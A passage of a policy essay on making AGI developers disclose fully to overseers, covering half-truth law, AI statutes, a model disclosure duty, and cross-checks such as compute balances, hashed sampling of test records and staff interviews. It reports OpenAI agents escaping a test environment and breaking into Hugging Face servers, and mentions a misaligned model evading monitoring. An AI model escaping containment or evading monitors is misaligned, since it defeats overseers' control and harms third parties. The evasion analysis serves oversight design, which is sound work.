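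The ruling would protect an AGI project less than it seems to. In a footnote, Burger contrasted testimony with fraud, where the law goes further in punishing true statements that create a false impression. It does so because a fraudster "selects and arranges the representations", whereas a witness answers what the lawyer chooses to ask. A project that writes its own risk report also selects and arranges what it says.

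### Half-truths

US securities law forbids half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out a critical qualification. The US Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) settled how far one of that law's main anti-fraud rules extends. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil that is about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a UN agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

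An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends that might affect its income. The court held unanimously that investors cannot use the anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence. They must point to something the company said that the omission made misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission could still punish Macquarie for breaking the disclosure regulation.

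The Supreme Court did not explain when a half-truth is misleading enough to be unlawful, or what qualifies as a statement, according to Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach*. A case about driverless cars gives some idea. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let some of their main claims proceed, without finding that fraud had occurred. The judge compared Cruise's public account with what it had to report to regulators, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026).

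A company can comply with a ban on half-truths by saying less or by being vaguer. Pao and his colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, recommend plain, non-technical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a precise definition. They also suggest checking for words such as "all" and "fully". This is sensible advice for a client, and some of it would make statements more accurate. But in the experiment by Deversi and his colleagues, vague reports were worse for naive readers than precise ones.

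### Facts that someone must report

Stronger laws require a person or company to disclose specific facts, so that silence about them is itself a breach. For example, section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1, leaves out "a material fact required to be stated therein". The US Supreme Court contrasted this wording with the rule in Macquarie's case.

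Anthropic made its plainest admission about the pace of its research in its amended S-1, where it stated that it had met its own threshold. Its lawyers may well have been thinking of section 11, although METR had published its own conclusion five days earlier, which would have made a vaguer filing hard to defend.

The 2020 aircraft law and the nuclear Additional Protocol also list what a manufacturer or a state must declare. Such lists are easy to apply, but their writers have to foresee what will matter. A list written for AI developers in 2023 might have omitted how much of a company's research its own models were doing.

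### Fair presentation

A firm that buys insurance knows far more about its own risks than the insurer does, so English law has long required it to volunteer what it knows. The *Insurance Act 2015*, which applies across the UK to insurance bought for business purposes, restated this as a duty of "fair presentation". That duty has several parts that the weaker laws lack.

The firm must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. Its knowledge includes what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. It ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, including a search of information held by its agents. A fact is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to take the risk or on what terms, even if the firm considered it unimportant.

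The firm also can't use deliberate ignorance as an excuse. The Act treats those managers as knowing anything they suspected but deliberately avoided confirming, which the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* call "blind eye" knowledge.

The requirement most relevant to burying information in volume is that the firm's disclosure must be "reasonably clear and accessible" to a prudent insurer. According to the government's notes, this targets "data dumps", in which an insurer receives an overwhelming amount of undigested information. A very brief or cryptic account would not satisfy the rule either. A firm that leaves something out can still comply if it disclosed enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more questions.

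An insurer has a remedy only if it can show that, given a fair presentation, it would have refused the business or offered different terms. If the breach was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium. If the breach was innocent, the remedy is proportionate. For example, if a firm paid a premium of £60,000 and the insurer would have charged £100,000 had it known everything, the insurer has to pay only 60% of each claim, even if no one proves that the firm meant to deceive.

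One exception would be dangerous in AI oversight. The firm need not disclose what the insurer already knows or ought to know, unless the insurer asks. The insurer ought to know a fact if one of its employees knew it and should have passed it to the person deciding on the policy. Boeing could have made a similar argument about MCAS, since part of the FAA had heard that the system's range had grown. Passengers on a plane have no say in whether a regulator's departments share information, though it may be reasonable to expect an insurer's departments to do so.

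The FBI's duty to disclose facts to the surveillance court was about as broad as an insurance buyer's duty to an insurer, but the FBI still left out what Steele's source had told it. A duty to tell the whole truth gives an overseer grounds to act on an omission, but someone has to find the omission first.

### The British candour bill

The UK Parliament is considering a duty of this kind for public bodies. A crush at the Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. An independent panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reported that the House of Commons unanimously passed the Public Office (Accountability) Bill on 14 July 2026, after a long dispute over whether it should cover the intelligence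 services.

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) set out the duty of an authority to tell an inquiry or inquest if it has relevant information, without waiting for a request. Once the inquiry directs it to help, the authority must point out anything likely to be particularly significant, correct errors and omissions in what it has supplied, and give a statement of its position. It must do all this without favouring its own interests. The person in charge must take all reasonable steps to make the authority comply. Someone who breaks the duty in order to impede an inquiry can go to prison for up to two years, and for some obligations under the duty, recklessness is enough.

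Some private companies would owe the duty too, including any whose service to a public authority significantly affected the public in the incident under investigation. The notes give the example of a supplier of defective software, as in the Post Office scandal. The duty might therefore apply to an AI developer with a government contract.

Intelligence services staff would report secret information to the head of their service, who must pass it to the inquiry. The head can apply to restrict its disclosure, but the inquiry must see as much of it as it needs to decide the application. Anthropic has not offered the House of Commons committee a comparable way to check whether its redactions are justified.

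The bill is not yet law. In July Lawless expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) page still showed it in the Lords on 26 November. A campaign group that wants the bill to cover members of both houses expects a vote on 7 December, according to ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*. Even if the bill passes, its main duty applies only once there is an inquiry or an inquest, usually after people have died, but an overseer of an AGI project would need the same candour before then.

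### Where AI law stands

The main laws on frontier AI mostly forbid half-truths and require a few specific reports, but none imposes a general duty of fair presentation.

California's SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models. A developer is not liable if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic could probably have relied on this defence for its August sentence, since its central estimate really was below two.

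SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", normally every three months. This matters because a company may use its most capable models for months before it releases them, if it ever does. But in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that the law does not specify what information about internal use a developer should disclose. The developer also writes both the assessment and the summary.

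The law allows a developer to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by removing passages from the documents it has to publish. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This makes each redaction visible and preserves the removed text, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to read that text. The rule covers a developer's own publications, so it probably would not apply to Anthropic's redactions in METR's report.

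New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but it requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. Pao and colleagues note that the Act explicitly forbids materially false or misleading statements in these reports to regulators.

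Connecticut's recently enacted S.B. 5 requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk. No outsider receives the summary, but a director who has read it can't later claim ignorance, and in a lawsuit the summary could show that the company knew more than it told the public. The daily report with the Repo 105 column was the equivalent in the Lehman case.

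The EU's AI Act is the only one of these four laws that explicitly penalises incomplete information. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". However, this applies to replies to the Commission's requests, so the Commission has to know what to ask for. The Act's voluntary code of practice partly fills the gap. A developer that signs it must describe in its reports how it uses the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and his colleagues criticise this requirement, as they do SB 53, for not specifying which facts to give.

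| Law | In force | What a developer must not do | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | send the state materially false or misleading reports | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

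The European penalty is much larger. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. A million dollars is trivial to such a company, so in California and New York the harm to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

These laws have hardly any enforcement record. When Pao and his colleagues looked for precedents in June 2026, their examples came from older securities and consumer law. The main court case they describe is about a different Californian law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The developer xAI asked a federal judge to suspend that law, and appealed after the judge refused in March 2026.

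The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor with access to a company's records might well find omissions that a regulator reading its reports would miss. But because the accord is voluntary, a company that withheld something from its auditor would not be breaking the law merely by departing from the accord.

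### What a partner state could use

Almost none of this would help a foreign government that depended on an American AGI project. Developers send their SB 53 and RAISE reports to state authorities, and only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach. The Connecticut reports stay inside the company. The British bill would bind public bodies and their contractors in the UK, and only at inquiries held there.

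The EU is better placed because the Commission can demand information from a foreign company that offers a model in Europe, which gives member states some indirect leverage. But a project that kept its model in-house might fall outside the AI Act. A government that owned shares in the project could sue over half-truths, as any investor could, but the suit would be for its losses on the shares. It would learn what the project had concealed only if the case got far enough for the court to order the project to produce documents.

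A partner state would therefore have to write the duty into its own agreement with the project. The Insurance Act is a better starting point than the AI laws because it governs a similar relationship. One party has to commit itself based on the other's account, and can change or cancel the deal if that account was unfair.

### A model duty

The clauses below adapt the insurance duty and the British bill to an AGI project. They could go into a treaty, a contract or a licence.

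> Scope. The project shall disclose every material fact about the capabilities, safety, security and use of its AI systems, including systems it uses only internally.

This does not depend on a model's size. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a project with a more efficient method could build an equally capable model with fewer. An annex could list facts that are always material. Charnock and colleagues suggest good candidates, such as how long internal models work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the project has tested its models' ability to fool the systems that monitor them.

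> Before each report, the project must search its records and question the staff responsible for training, testing and security. The project is treated as knowing anything those staff know, or suspected but deliberately avoided confirming.

The Insurance Act treats a company as knowing only what a fairly small group of people know. That is too narrow for an AGI project, because the engineer who sees a worrying result may be several levels below management. The *Explanatory Notes* also say that a reasonable search may not be expected to get an employee to confess to negligence. So the project would need a way for staff to report their own mistakes without losing their jobs.

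> A fact is material if it could change the answer to a question that the overseer has put in writing or has to decide. If there is doubt about whether a fact is material, the overseer shall see it and judge.

In the audit of the FBI's wiretap applications, the Department of Justice decided which of its own errors were material. Under this clause, the reader decides what is material. The clause also makes evasive answers like Bronston's pointless, because the project has to address what the overseer is trying to find out, even if the question was badly worded.

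> Contrary evidence. Beside each main conclusion, the project shall give the best evidence against it, the range of its own estimates and any serious disagreement among its staff.

If this had applied to Anthropic's public report in August, the company would have had to print the doubts stated in the private version next to "not yet by a factor of 2".

> Form. Each report shall open with a summary, no longer than the overseer allows, that identifies the most significant facts and where to find the evidence. The project shall list everything it has withheld, with reasons, and keep the originals.

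The length limit applies only to the summary, so the project can't use it as an excuse to leave things out of the report. Under this rule, Iraq could still have delivered its 12,000 pages, but it would have had to say at the front which pages contained new information.

> If the project learns that a report was wrong or incomplete, or has become misleading, it shall correct the report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. It shall send the correction to every overseer that received the report.

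Fifteen days is California's limit for incidents and could reasonably be shorter. The last sentence is meant to prevent split disclosure like Boeing's.

> Signatories. The head of the project and the person who supervised the work shall each sign the report and certify that they have asked whether any material fact is missing from it and know of none.

The British bill puts responsibility on the person in charge, who has the power to make staff cooperate. But that person may not know the details, as FBI headquarters managers often did not. Requiring a second signature from someone who knows the details would address this while keeping the person in charge responsible.

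A partner state could hardly fine a project in another country, so the agreement should give it the same remedies as an insurer. If the partner shows that it would have acted differently had it received a fair account, it could renegotiate the terms. After a deliberate or reckless breach, it could leave and recover what it had paid. This remedy would be worth little to a partner that relied on the project for its security and had no alternative.

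### Objections to the duty

The duty would leave some hard cases, and a lawyer for the project might object that it is too vague. Burger raised a similar worry about perjury, that witnesses would not know how far they were responsible for a questioner's misunderstanding. Written questions from the overseer and a list of facts that are always material would leave fewer hard cases, and the project could ask for a ruling in advance. Reserving criminal penalties for people who conceal things deliberately or recklessly would also help, because an honest misjudgement would then somewhat weaken the project's bargaining position but would not send anyone to prison.

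Over-reporting is a more serious practical risk. Staff who fear punishment for an omission will report everything, and the overseer will receive more than it can review. The summary helps because it forces the project to choose what matters most and makes two people answerable for the choice. The overseer also needs the power to exclude information it does not want. Under the British bill, the head of an inquiry can tell whole categories of people not to notify it. The Ministry of Justice cites the Covid-19 inquiry, where a great many officials held something relevant. An overseer that used this power carelessly could miss important information, so it should exempt routine matters and not whole subjects.

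Trade secrets more often justify limiting who sees a fact than withholding it from every overseer. Charnock and his colleagues propose giving the public high-level summaries and the regulator the details, and replacing raw figures for computing power with normalised ones that still show a trend. They acknowledge that regulators might still find a company's practices concerning, though disclosure is partly meant to reveal such practices. A partner state with AI companies of its own is harder to satisfy. It could agree to let an examiner trusted by both sides read the original and decide whether each redaction is justified, much as an inquiry would under the British bill.

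Some facts are dangerous in themselves, such as the steps by which a model helped a tester design a pathogen. The overseer needs to know that the model could do this, how reliably, and what the project did next, but it rarely needs the steps. A few cleared specialists can check the rest on the project's premises. Descriptions of safeguards are harder to handle, because the overseer must know how the safeguards fail to judge them, and the same details could help an attacker. Charnock and his colleagues add that a misaligned model might use these details to evade monitoring, so such reports should also stay out of training data and off systems that the project's models can read.

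The duty might also discourage testing, since a project need not report a result it doesn't have. Suppose again that an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has passed a danger threshold, and that it will halt the model if its estimate goes above 50%. The project can run a test that is always right, but must report the result. If it runs the test, there is a 30% chance that the overseer will halt the model. If it doesn't, the estimate stays at 30% and the model goes ahead. A project that cares only about avoiding a halt will therefore not run the test.

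The rule on deliberate ignorance helps only if someone already suspected a problem. The overseer can do better by requiring specific tests and treating an untested model as if it had failed them. The project then has a strong reason to test, because skipping the test guarantees a halt and running it leads to one only 30% of the time. This would be harsh on an honest project when no good test exists yet, and the overseer might have to accept other evidence until one does. The project could also run a weak version of the test, so the overseer would have to set a minimum standard and check how the project ran it.

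## Cross-checks that regulators and partner states could run

In the earlier cases, exposing an omission usually took a cross-check. A cross-check compares a report with evidence that its author did not choose or does not control, such as the dust in North Korea's glove boxes or the FBI's own case files. An AGI project's overseers could plan their cross-checks in advance and write the access they need into a licence or agreement.

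### A balance of computing power

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Chips are easier to count than data or ideas, so an overseer can estimate how many operations a project's chips carried out in a given period and subtract those used in the training runs the project declared. Nuclear inspectors calculate unaccounted material in the same way. A large remainder could mean that the project left a whole training run out of its reports.

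Suppose a project has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. They run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, which means that on average they reach 40% of their theoretical speed. The total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the declared runs add up to 2.4 × 10^26, the project has not accounted for 0.7 × 10^26.

The least certain figure is the 40% utilisation. An error of five percentage points would change the estimate by about 0.4 × 10^26 operations, and if the chips averaged 31%, no compute is missing. The gap therefore justifies asking questions but doesn't support a finding. It is still too large to ignore, even though a hidden run of that size would fall below California's threshold for a frontier model.

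Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that there is no simple way to tell from physical measurements how fast a chip is computing. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Chips also often repeat operations during training to save memory. An overseer that estimates the total from power use will count the repeats, but the project may have declared only the distinct operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations that took 1.5 × 10^25. In the case above, repeats of 30% would explain the whole gap, so the overseer should first ask how the project counted its operations.

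The overseer also has to choose between the risk of missing hidden computation and the risk of wrongly suspecting an honest project. If it assumes 40% and the project's engineers achieve 50%, the project can hide 0.8 × 10^26 operations and its accounts will still balance exactly. Assuming the highest plausible figure prevents this, but an honest project with mediocre software will then seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest using a figure that is achievable in practice and helping honest projects reach it. They put that figure at around 50% for training, which makes 40% too generous to the project.

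A project can underreport its work even when the meters are accurate. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and the readings from a second server fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The project did 200 of each task but declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, which hides half its work. The overseer can reject this declaration because a sensible operator would have swapped the tasks to get twice as many operations from each server.

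For the basic balance, the overseer needs a count of the chips and tamper-evident electricity meters on the equipment that powers them, but no access to the model, its data or its code. It should read the meters often or at random times to prevent window dressing like the banks' at quarter-end. The balance can still close if the project mislabels a run, for instance by describing it as a customer-service model while training something else. To check the labels, an overseer could rerun randomly chosen portions of a declared run on computers that both sides trust. This check is much more intrusive because it requires the code and data.

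The balance should cover running models as well as training them. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what share of the computing used to run models goes to internal models, because a shift towards internal use can indicate that a company is automating its research. Meters that separated internal from external use would give the overseer a figure to compare with the reported share.

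The overseer would have to look at chip sales, satellite images and electricity supply to find a data centre that the project never listed. In mid-2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated that it could be ready in less than a year. Baker and colleagues were more cautious and expected that a determined state could get around most of the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress on them.

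### Random samples of test records

A closed balance shows that the project declared its runs, but not that it reported its safety test results honestly. To check those results, the overseer can compare a random sample of test records with the raw output.

Suppose a project lists 2,000 records and has misreported 20 of them. If the overseer rechecks 200 at random, each misreported record has a 90% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all 20 is roughly 0.9^20, or 12%. The overseer therefore finds at least one about 88% of the time. With a sample of 50, that falls to about 40%.

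| Misreported records among 2,000 | Chance of finding one with a sample of 50 | With a sample of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 12% | 41% |
| 20 | 40% | 88% |
| 100 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The top row, where only one record is misreported, matters most because a project with one alarming result has to misreport only that record. A sample of a tenth of the list will miss it nine times out of ten. Sampling is much better at catching a project that habitually shades its results than one that tells a single well-chosen lie. The overseer can improve its odds by rechecking every record that bears on a danger threshold and sampling the rest. It should also be careful not to read too much into a clean result, since a clean sample of 200 rules out 29 or more misreported records with 95% confidence, but there could easily be five.

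The project must not be able to alter a record after it learns that the overseer has picked it. Baker and colleagues suggest sampling from hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file by a standard method, and any change to the file changes the string. The project first hands over the hashes of all 2,000 records. The overseer then picks 200, and the project has to produce files that match those hashes. A thief would learn very little about the tests from the hashes alone.

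Rechecking a disclosure requires more than reviewing documents. The FBI's accuracy procedure matched sentences with supporting documents but missed information elsewhere in those documents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors reproduce a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described. They think this could detect cherry-picked results, provided the sampled areas are typical.

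An overseer who samples from the project's own list of records can't find a record the project left off, so the overseer needs a list from another source. With an automatic log of every test job, the overseer could pick jobs from the log and ask for the matching records, as auditors do to find unrecorded debts. If the log showed 2,150 test jobs and the project had listed 2,000 records, the project would have to explain the other 150.

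### Comparing audiences and versions

An AGI project will describe the same facts to the public, regulators, investors and partner states. Suppose a model scores 48% on a test with a danger threshold of 50%. The project could tell the public that the model is below the threshold, warn investors that it may reach the threshold within months, and give the regulator the score. Each statement is true, and only someone who reads all three will notice that the public got the most reassuring one.

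An overseer could compare the versions by choosing perhaps twenty important questions, setting each audience's answers side by side, and asking the project to explain every difference in figures, thresholds or expressed certainty. This would have revealed the two descriptions of MCAS that Boeing gave to different parts of the FAA, and the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and the more doubtful private estimate. It works best against framing and split disclosure. Many differences will have innocent explanations, such as a trade secret or a reader who needs less detail.

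*Lazy Prices* (2020), a finance paper by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, tested the value of comparing successive versions of a report, using US companies' annual and quarterly filings. Companies mostly reuse their previous text with small edits. Those that changed more tended to earn lower returns for shareholders over the following months, although their share prices hardly moved when the filings came out. Investors evidently had not compared the versions, even though both were public. Changes to passages about lawsuits and risks were especially informative.

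That pattern is an average over very many filings, so one rewritten paragraph is only a reason to read closely. An AGI project changes much faster than an ordinary company, and its reports should change with it. A safeguard description that stays word for word the same through three new models may deserve as much suspicion as a rewritten one.

AI readers should make it harder to hide a fact among thousands of pages. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, people had a minute to add up as many as twenty numbers, which a computer can do instantly. A language model can read thousands of pages, compare them with last year's and list every figure that has changed. It could run on the project's premises and pass on only its answers, which would address some of the objections about secrecy.

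AI also helps the project write its disclosures. A project could generate thousands of pages of accurate, relevant and harmless detail at almost no cost. It could also test drafts on the AI systems that overseers use and reword an awkward passage until they stopped flagging it. An AGI project would probably have a better model than its overseer, or the overseer might be using the project's own product. On balance, AI probably still helps the overseer more, because the overseer can use it to ask a specific question such as "What was the highest score on any biological test?", and padding does little to hide the answer. An overseer can measure how well its AI system reads disclosures by planting awkward facts in old reports and counting how many the system finds.

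An overseer needs every version of a project's reports to compare them, and confidentiality laws may prevent regulators from exchanging them. The comparison also can't reveal a fact that the project left out of all of them. A project that expects the comparison may make all its reports equally vague.

### Private interviews with staff

Staff may know about facts missing from logs and reports, including tests the project decided not to run. A hidden training run would need engineers, data centre technicians, and people to buy the chips and pay for the electricity. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to being ready, since they require no new technology.

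An employee who asks to see an inspector attracts attention. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the project regularly send a range of relevant employees to a nearby building that the overseer controls. All visits last the same length of time, so nobody can tell who said something important. During the visit, the employee can read the project's confidential declarations about their own work while representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. The overseer can then learn that a declaration is wrong without reading it. Even employees who suspected nothing may spot a false statement.

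The method works better when more people know about a hidden run. If 30 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 79%. With five people, it is 23%. These figures are invented, and assuming independence overstates the chance of a report, because a project would share its secrets with the people it trusted most. The project could also send impostors or leave out key employees, though the overseer could check names against published research.

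Rewarding whistleblowers can help. The SEC awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Awards are 10% to 30% of the fines that the tips contributed to, so those fines must have totaled at least $2 billion. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so an overseer should pay only for tips it has independently confirmed.

Staff will say little to an evaluator if they think they could be fired for it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

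The researchers dispute this. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

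The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI gave no details that outsiders could check, though a company does need to trust people who handle its secrets. The researchers are not neutral either. But other employees can become more careful without knowing who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

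An overseer could prevent some of these disputes by settling in advance what staff may tell it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the overseer and the project jointly define the protected disclosures. An employee could describe a possible violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not copy models, data or code. An agreement might also require the project to notify the overseer before dismissing anyone who deals with the overseer, and to let the overseer interview that person. The project could still dismiss staff who leaked secrets, but it would have to give its reasons to the overseer, who could check them.

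### Outside evaluators and their terms

Few governments employ many people who can test a frontier model, so much of this work falls to nonprofits such as METR. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also gave the company an "assurance checklist" to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading. A checklist, like Eurostat's question to Greece about its swaps, stops a developer from misleading merely by staying silent. But the evaluator is relying on the company's word until other evidence confirms the answers.

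Evaluators also depend on the terms that companies accept. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms. The companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. They had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

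A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. All four companies that METR names stayed, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth began the process, disliked what METR was finding, and withdrew. The unpublished antidepressant trials posed the same problem. Publishing a list of participants at the start would solve it. METR probably agreed to let companies withdraw this way because they might otherwise have refused to join.

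METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. A commenter on the post wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That fairly describes a voluntary system, though METR did publish uncomfortable conclusions and the reasons to be wary of them.

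The terms of its later work at Anthropic were better in one respect, since METR had an explicit right to disclose redactions.

Confidentiality rules also limit evaluators. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and it restricts knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers working on it. These precautions are sensible, because few companies would share anything without them. But a researcher who sees a company mislead the public has to wait for METR to say so through official channels. An overseer that wants evaluators to compare public and private accounts should give them a confidential way to report discrepancies to it immediately.

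Outside evaluators' access grew quickly in the autumn. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something similar in September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. He also noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. As he says, OpenAI's description is plausibly true, but a reader who had forgotten Altman's promise would think the company had kept it.

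Evaluators disagree about what they should do with such access. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly undermine their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. This would give them a definite task and produce a result that the public can understand. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the science of measuring these risks is immature. This approach also lets the developer choose which claims are checked, so an evaluator could confirm every one and never look at the matter that worried the developer's own staff. The overseer should therefore write some of the claims itself.

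### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how hard the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from a short examination of one system to continuous verification of the whole company:

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Can detect | Can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | any intentional concealment |
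| 2 | months | $1 million or more | carelessness, cherry-picked test results | undisclosed training runs, problems in unsampled areas |
| 3 | several years | several million dollars a year | most concealment, major undisclosed runs | corrupted monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
| 4 | continuous | several million dollars a year | deliberate deception, including selective disclosure and fairly small hidden runs | entirely new methods of evasion |

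At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At the second, they rely mainly on direct evidence, including test logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic seem closer to the second level than to the first, although METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

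Brundage and colleagues mention selective disclosure by name only at the fourth level, which they describe as "treaty-grade" and think the United States and China might need in order to verify each other's compliance with safety standards. This level would combine most of the other cross-checks. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies would have full access to the company, inspect its sites at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn a bounty for revealing unaccounted-for computing power. In January 2026 they considered this level infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year would be a small expense for an AGI project. The unfinished technology and the project's reluctance to be watched that closely are more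 serious obstacles.

An audit finding can be technically true and still mislead. A developer has many models at once, including internal research versions and versions for particular customers. If auditors examine the main product and find it safe, their finding is accurate, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a verdict on the company. The finding can also go out of date, as Boeing's description of MCAS did. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should state the model version and safeguards it covers, and lapse or lose its grade automatically when these change. An overseer could also require the project to state an audit's level and scope whenever it cites one.

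### A partner state with few experts

A partner state that helped pay for an AGI project abroad may have only a handful of people who could evaluate a model, and no power to compel testimony there, but it can still run simpler checks. If some of the project's data centres are on its territory, it can find out from its electricity suppliers how much power the centres use. It can also compare what the project tells it with what the project tells investors and the public, which takes more patience than technical skill.

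A partner state could also pool inspectors with other partners. Ten states that each paid $500,000 a year could afford roughly the third level of assurance at the prices above, and could recruit specialists whom none of them could attract alone. The inspectors would give every member the same findings on the same day, so the project could not play one partner off against another. If the project objected that some members have AI companies of their own, the pool could let only inspectors from other states see the most sensitive methods. A shared team also has to agree on its conclusions, and a member close to the project could weaken them, so each inspector should have the right to record a dissent.

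A second measure is to put an unredacted copy of every report in escrow with a neutral holder, who releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a serious accident or a referee's ruling. The partner does not see the secrets now, but the project knows that someone may later compare the full text with the version it sent. The holder would be an obvious target for spies. If the project considers that risk too great, it can keep the original and give the partner only its hash. The partner could later use the hash to prove that the project had altered the document, but not to recover the original if the project destroyed it. Neither arrangement preserves facts that the project never wrote down.

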